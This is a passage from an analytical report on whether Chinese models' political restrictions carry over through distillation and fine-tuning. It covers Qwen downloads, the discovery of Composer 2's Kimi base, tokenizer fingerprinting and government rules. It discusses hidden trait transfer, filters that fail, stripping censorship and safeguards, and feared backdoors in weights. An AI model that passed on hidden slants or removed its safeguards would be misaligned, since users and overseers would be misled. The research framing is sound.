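|---|---|---|
| Subject of the training data | Finance | General |
| What the teacher wrote | Short hints, by Penligent's account | Complete answers |
| Amount | A few hundred examples | About 20,000 answers |
| Student before training | Finished assistant, 120 billion weights | Pretrained only, 3 billion weights |

The subject of the data is perhaps the most likely cause. Conmy filtered out content sensitive to China but not political content in general, and follow-up work by other researchers suggests that the general political content may be responsible. A student model might learn to side with official accounts from Qwen's answers about other governments, and then do the same for China. That would be closer to ordinary imitation than to subliminal learning, and finance problems would include few such answers to imitate.

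The student's earlier training probably matters too. A pretrained model has no settled way of answering questions, so 20,000 examples from one teacher could determine most of its behaviour. GPT-OSS already had a settled way of answering, which a few hundred local corrections were unlikely to change.

Conmy's follow-up suggests that adding good answers works better than deleting bad ones. When the training set also included 660 questions about China with Qwen's answers, the student's rate of false denials rose to 48%. When it instead included honest answers from Google's Gemma to the same questions, the rate fell to about 5%. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, from a Google DeepMind team, reports that filtering fine-tuning data also often works surprisingly badly against other traits, such as a tendency to express negative emotion.

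### The test that is still missing

In the summer of 2026, cgorlla wrote that CTGT would next try distilling a Chinese teacher model into a student built on a Chinese base model such as Qwen. CTGT doesn't appear to have published a result by early December.

If CTGT again uses DeepSeek as the teacher, the teacher and student will have similar restrictions but different starting weights, so the argument from a shared base won't apply. Theory predicts the most transfer when a Qwen teacher trains a student built on the same Qwen base.

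That pairing is hard to measure, however. Conmy first tried a Qwen base and found it already so restricted that the results meant little. In the formula for the share, an error in the student's gap has a larger effect when the base is already restricted. If the base's gap is 35 points and the teacher's is 45, a 2-point error in the student's gap changes the share by 20 percentage points. With an unrestricted base, the same error changes it by about 4.

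Researchers could avoid this problem by using the same American model as teacher and student. They could fine-tune a copy of Llama to follow the official line in its answers about China, have it solve finance problems, and train the original Llama on the solutions. Teacher and student would then share a base model with almost no restrictions. Training a second student on solutions from an unaltered Llama would show how much the finance training alone changes the answers.

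## How companies and governments handle models of Chinese origin

Alibaba's Qwen models had more than three billion downloads by August 2026, and developers had made over 300,000 derivatives, according to company figures in Rai's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026). Many products must therefore contain a Chinese model, but few rules require companies to tell their customers. The US government has mostly restricted what its own agencies may use, and the main order in force concerns data security, not how models answer political questions.

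### What download counts leave out

The totals depend heavily on what is counted. The second figure below covers only Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and comes from CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026). The last three come from *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which tracks about 1,500 leading language models on Hugging Face.

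| Models | Downloads | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | over 3 billion | All platforms, by Alibaba's count, August 2026 |
| Qwen | 2.045 billion | Hugging Face, 2026 only, up to August |
| Qwen | 942.1 million | Leading language models on Hugging Face, total to March 2026 |
| DeepSeek | 128.2 million | The same, to January 2026 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.7 million | One model on Hugging Face, to May 2026 |

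These download counts include every request for a model's files. Software that fetches a small model for a nightly test adds hundreds of downloads a year, while a bank that copies a model once for its whole staff adds one. This inflates the figures for small models, which are Qwen's speciality. DeepSeek has far fewer downloads than Qwen, but in January 2026 its models handled 31.1% of the open-model text on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models.

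Counts of derivatives vary even more. According to Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives in August, with 180 to 210 new ones a day. Sarah Cook, writing for the think tank CEPA, cites a figure of roughly 2,800 from a study of late 2025. Growth can't explain the difference, because at that rate there would have been more than 100,000 at the start of 2026. The lower figure probably covers only some Qwen models. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), 1.5% of all repositories on Hugging Face receive 99.2% of downloads, so most derivatives also have few users.

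None of these counts shows how many people read a model's answers, or whether a derivative kept its base model's political restrictions.

### How Composer 2's origin came out

When Cursor launched its coding model Composer 2 in March 2026, it didn't mention that the model was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. VentureBeat reports that a developer called Fynn found out within hours by routing Cursor's traffic through a local server and reading the model's name in a request. Moonshot then publicly congratulated Cursor. Its statement, reproduced by Willison (2026), described an authorised commercial partnership in which Cursor used Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss", according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech*. Digital Applied (2026) reports that Cursor named Kimi K2.5 when it launched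 Composer 2.5 in May.

A licence can force a company to disclose which model its product uses, but this one may not have. The Kimi K2 licence, which Willison (2026) quotes in a later post, requires commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to "prominently display" the model's name in their interface. The terms for K2.5 were nearly identical. Moonshot's friendly statement suggests that it had no complaint, and the arrangement with Fireworks may have had separate terms. Smaller products are exempt from the display requirement. The standard MIT licence, which Moonshot adapted, requires only that copies of the software carry a copyright notice, and users of an online service never receive a copy.

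Cursor later explained its choice of Kimi in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026). It had compared possible base models on programming knowledge, state tracking, how efficiently they ran and how well they predicted Cursor's own code. It then trained Kimi on a large body of text, mostly code, and followed this with reinforcement learning on coding tasks.

These criteria didn't include political answers, which is understandable for a coding tool. eWeek reports that Kimi accounted for only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2, but any political restrictions may not have shrunk in proportion, because even a lot of training on code does little to directly change a model's answers about Taiwan.

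### Technical signs of a base model

If a company doesn't disclose its base model, outsiders can check whether its model shares a tokenizer, the component that splits text into units called tokens, with a known model. Developers usually keep the base model's tokenizer because the weights depend on how it numbers the tokens. Many services report how many tokens a request used, so an investigator can send unusual strings and compare the counts with those from known tokenizers. Subtracting one request's count from another's cancels out the tokens added by any hidden instruction of fixed length.

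If an unrelated tokenizer had a one-in-five chance of matching the token count for each string, and the strings were independent, the probability of 20 matches would be 0.2²⁰, or about one in 100 trillion. The match would identify the tokenizer almost beyond doubt, but not the weights, since a developer can train a new model with someone else's tokenizer.

A model's tokenizer doesn't reveal whether the model was distilled from another. DeepSeek's distilled Llama models, for example, use Llama's tokenizer even though they were trained on answers from a DeepSeek model. Asking a model who made it isn't reliable either, since a model trained on Claude's answers may identify itself as Claude.

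### Chinese weights in a "domestic" model

Some Japanese companies entered models built on Qwen as domestic base models in a government programme. The word "domestic" is defensible as a description of the company and the Japanese-language training, but misleading about the weights. Ito and Takaguchi could identify the weights' origin from outside, but a school or ministry that buys a finished product may see only the Japanese company's name.

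Models derived from Chinese ones vary widely in how restricted their answers are. A funding programme could require applicants to name their base model and publish test results showing how both it and their own model answer political questions. This would tell buyers more than the label "domestic" does, without excluding anyone.

### What governments have done

Most of the measures below concern who made a model or where its data goes.

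| Measure | Status in autumn 2026 | Main concern | Does it reach derivatives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security order on DeepSeek | In force | Data reaching China | Yes, products built on DeepSeek |
| China FIREWALL Act | Bill in the House | Developer's country | Yes, software that relies on a listed model |
| Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill | Proposal | Developer's identity | Yes, including distilled models |
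| Adding DeepSeek to the Entity List | Approved by a panel but not carried out | Exports to the company | No |
| White House guidance on "unbiased" AI | In force | Political content | Suppliers may have to disclose changes made for another government |
| EU AI Act | In force | Documentation and risk | Only some modified models |

The Homeland Security order dates from late July, but the department made it public only on 19 October, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*. It requires 102 civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove its software, including third-party applications built on its technology. ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that no public information shows any agency using DeepSeek before the order. Australia and Taiwan had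 already barred DeepSeek from government use in early 2025, also on security grounds.

Udinmwen (2026) notes in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* that the order doesn't affect private use and that agencies may struggle to find every product that contains DeepSeek. If a supplier hasn't disclosed a product's base model, the agency won't know to remove it.

China's commerce ministry called the measure discriminatory and accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security", according to Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The ministry described an order against Chinese companies in general, but the other reports mention only DeepSeek.

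An interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the US Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies on it. The administration has so far held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. A listing wouldn't by itself stop Americans from running model weights they had already downloaded.

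Two proposals in Congress would go further than the order. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes the China FIREWALL Act, which would bar federal agencies from using models by "foreign entities of concern" or buying software that relies on them. An American company that built a product on Qwen could then lose its federal customers. The other, Section 1651, would apply to the Department of Defense and names ten Chinese developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. It also covers any model whose weights or training outputs derive "substantially" from theirs through fine-tuning, distillation, compression or merging. Neither was law in mid-October.

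Section 1651 would sort models by origin, which is a poor guide to their political behaviour. It might exclude CTGT's student model, which showed no sign of DeepSeek's restrictions, if officials decided that a few hundred training examples made it "substantially" derived. It wouldn't exclude Mistral Medium on these grounds, even though that model denied the Xinjiang camps in nearly all of its Chinese-language answers.

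### Europe's rule for modified models

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, and a company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider itself. European Commission guidelines from July 2025 suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. The company's duties then cover only what it changed.

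If eWeek's figure is right, Cursor used about three times as much compute as the base model, which would put it far above that threshold. Nous Research would be far below it, yet its light retraining removed nearly all the official framing from Qwen3.8-27B's English answers. Someone could presumably add a political restriction with as little compute. Compute is therefore a bad measure of how much a modification changes a model's politics.

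The China Media Project alleges a transparency gap in Europe's rules, and for ordinary users it is right. The Act requires companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI system, but not which base model it uses. Cook also wants democracies to require disclosure of base models. This would be fairly easy for companies, since they normally know which weights they started from. Disclosing every teacher model would be harder, because training sets often contain text from several models, and some of that text was collected by others.

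### Data security and political content need different remedies

The risk of data reaching China depends mainly on where a model runs. Questions typed into DeepSeek's own app go to DeepSeek's servers, but an agency that downloads the weights and runs them on its own isolated computers sends no data out. The stated reason for the Homeland Security order therefore applies better to the app than to every product built on DeepSeek, though an agency may not be able to check where a supplier's product sends its requests. US officials also fear hidden backdoors in the weights, but Semafor reports that no one has produced solid evidence of them.

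Political restrictions are partly in a model's weights, so they may remain after the model is moved to an American server. A government could keep all its data from reaching China and still be using a model that repeats Beijing's position on Taiwan. A politically neutral chatbot could still send every question to a foreign government.

### Gradual influence, tests and bans

People who want tighter rules worry more about millions of slightly slanted answers than about individual refusals. CTGT's founder told Semafor that US officials fear large-scale use of Chinese models could gradually move American society towards Beijing's worldview. Such a shift would be hard to notice.

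Cook argues that the slant already extends beyond China's internal affairs. Estonia's foreign intelligence service found that DeepSeek concealed key information about Estonian security. Asked about the atrocities in Bucha, Ukraine, the model added unprompted that China had consistently supported peace. The non-profit Policy Genome asked six models seven questions about the war. DeepSeek's English and Ukrainian answers were largely accurate, but several of its Russian answers endorsed Kremlin talking points or added misleading details.

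Seven questions are too few to estimate a rate, and an intelligence service that watches for foreign influence has reason to look for bad answers. A larger gap in this argument is that both studies examined what models wrote without measuring whether it changed readers' beliefs. But by the time there is proof that public opinion has changed, it could be too late to reverse the change. The market may not correct the problem either, since ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) found, as its title indicates, that censorship is not deterring buyers.

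Opponents of bans reply that anyone can measure these restrictions and often remove them. Jane Horvath, a lawyer at Gibson Dunn and formerly Apple's chief privacy officer, told Semafor that CTGT's research "calls into question whether it makes sense to ban these models", which she described as raw materials. A ban would take cheap, capable models away from every American company, including those that use them only for code or option pricing. Testing a model with a few hundred matched questions costs very little by comparison. A ban would also be hard to enforce, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

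People on this side of the debate tend to understate how hard testing is. A result in one language or for one copy of a model may not hold for another. Semafor also warns that if developers can easily remove censorship, others can remove safeguards against hacking.

For political content, testing models still seems better than excluding them by origin. Testing catches restrictions in models from any country and allows the use of derivatives that have none. But a customer who doesn't know that a product contains Qwen has no particular reason to ask it about Xinjiang, so testing works much better if companies have to name their base models. For sensitive government data, excluding a supplier can be reasonable even if its model answers every political question well.

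### American teachers, Chinese students

Text and skills also pass from American models to Chinese ones. In September 2026, three US agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" since late 2024 (Stan, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). China's commerce ministry rejects American accusations of trade secret theft and credits Chinese companies' progress to their own research.

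American developers have begun to make their models harder to distill. Anthropic said in October that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts and cut the amount of reasoning that outsiders could extract from its Claude models by 90% to 99%, Zhou reports. New limits on chips also put pressure on Chinese developers. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to at least a year if it loses all access to computing abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

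If the accusation against Moonshot is right, Composer 2 may be an American company's product built on Chinese weights that got some of their ability from American models. Semafor asks what nationality such a model has. A single nationality would not predict its behaviour, because different traits can come from different stages of its development. For example, a Qwen model can learn from its training data to call itself Claude and still repeat Beijing's position on Taiwan.

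A model's behaviours can have different origins, so it makes more sense to trace each one than to label the whole model by country. A refusal about Tiananmen Square may come from a Chinese developer's fine-tuning, a coding habit from an American teacher model, and a blocked answer from whichever company hosts the model. The label "Chinese" identifies a developer that must satisfy China's content rules if it offers a public service at home, but a buyer can't tell from it which restrictions remain in a particular copy.
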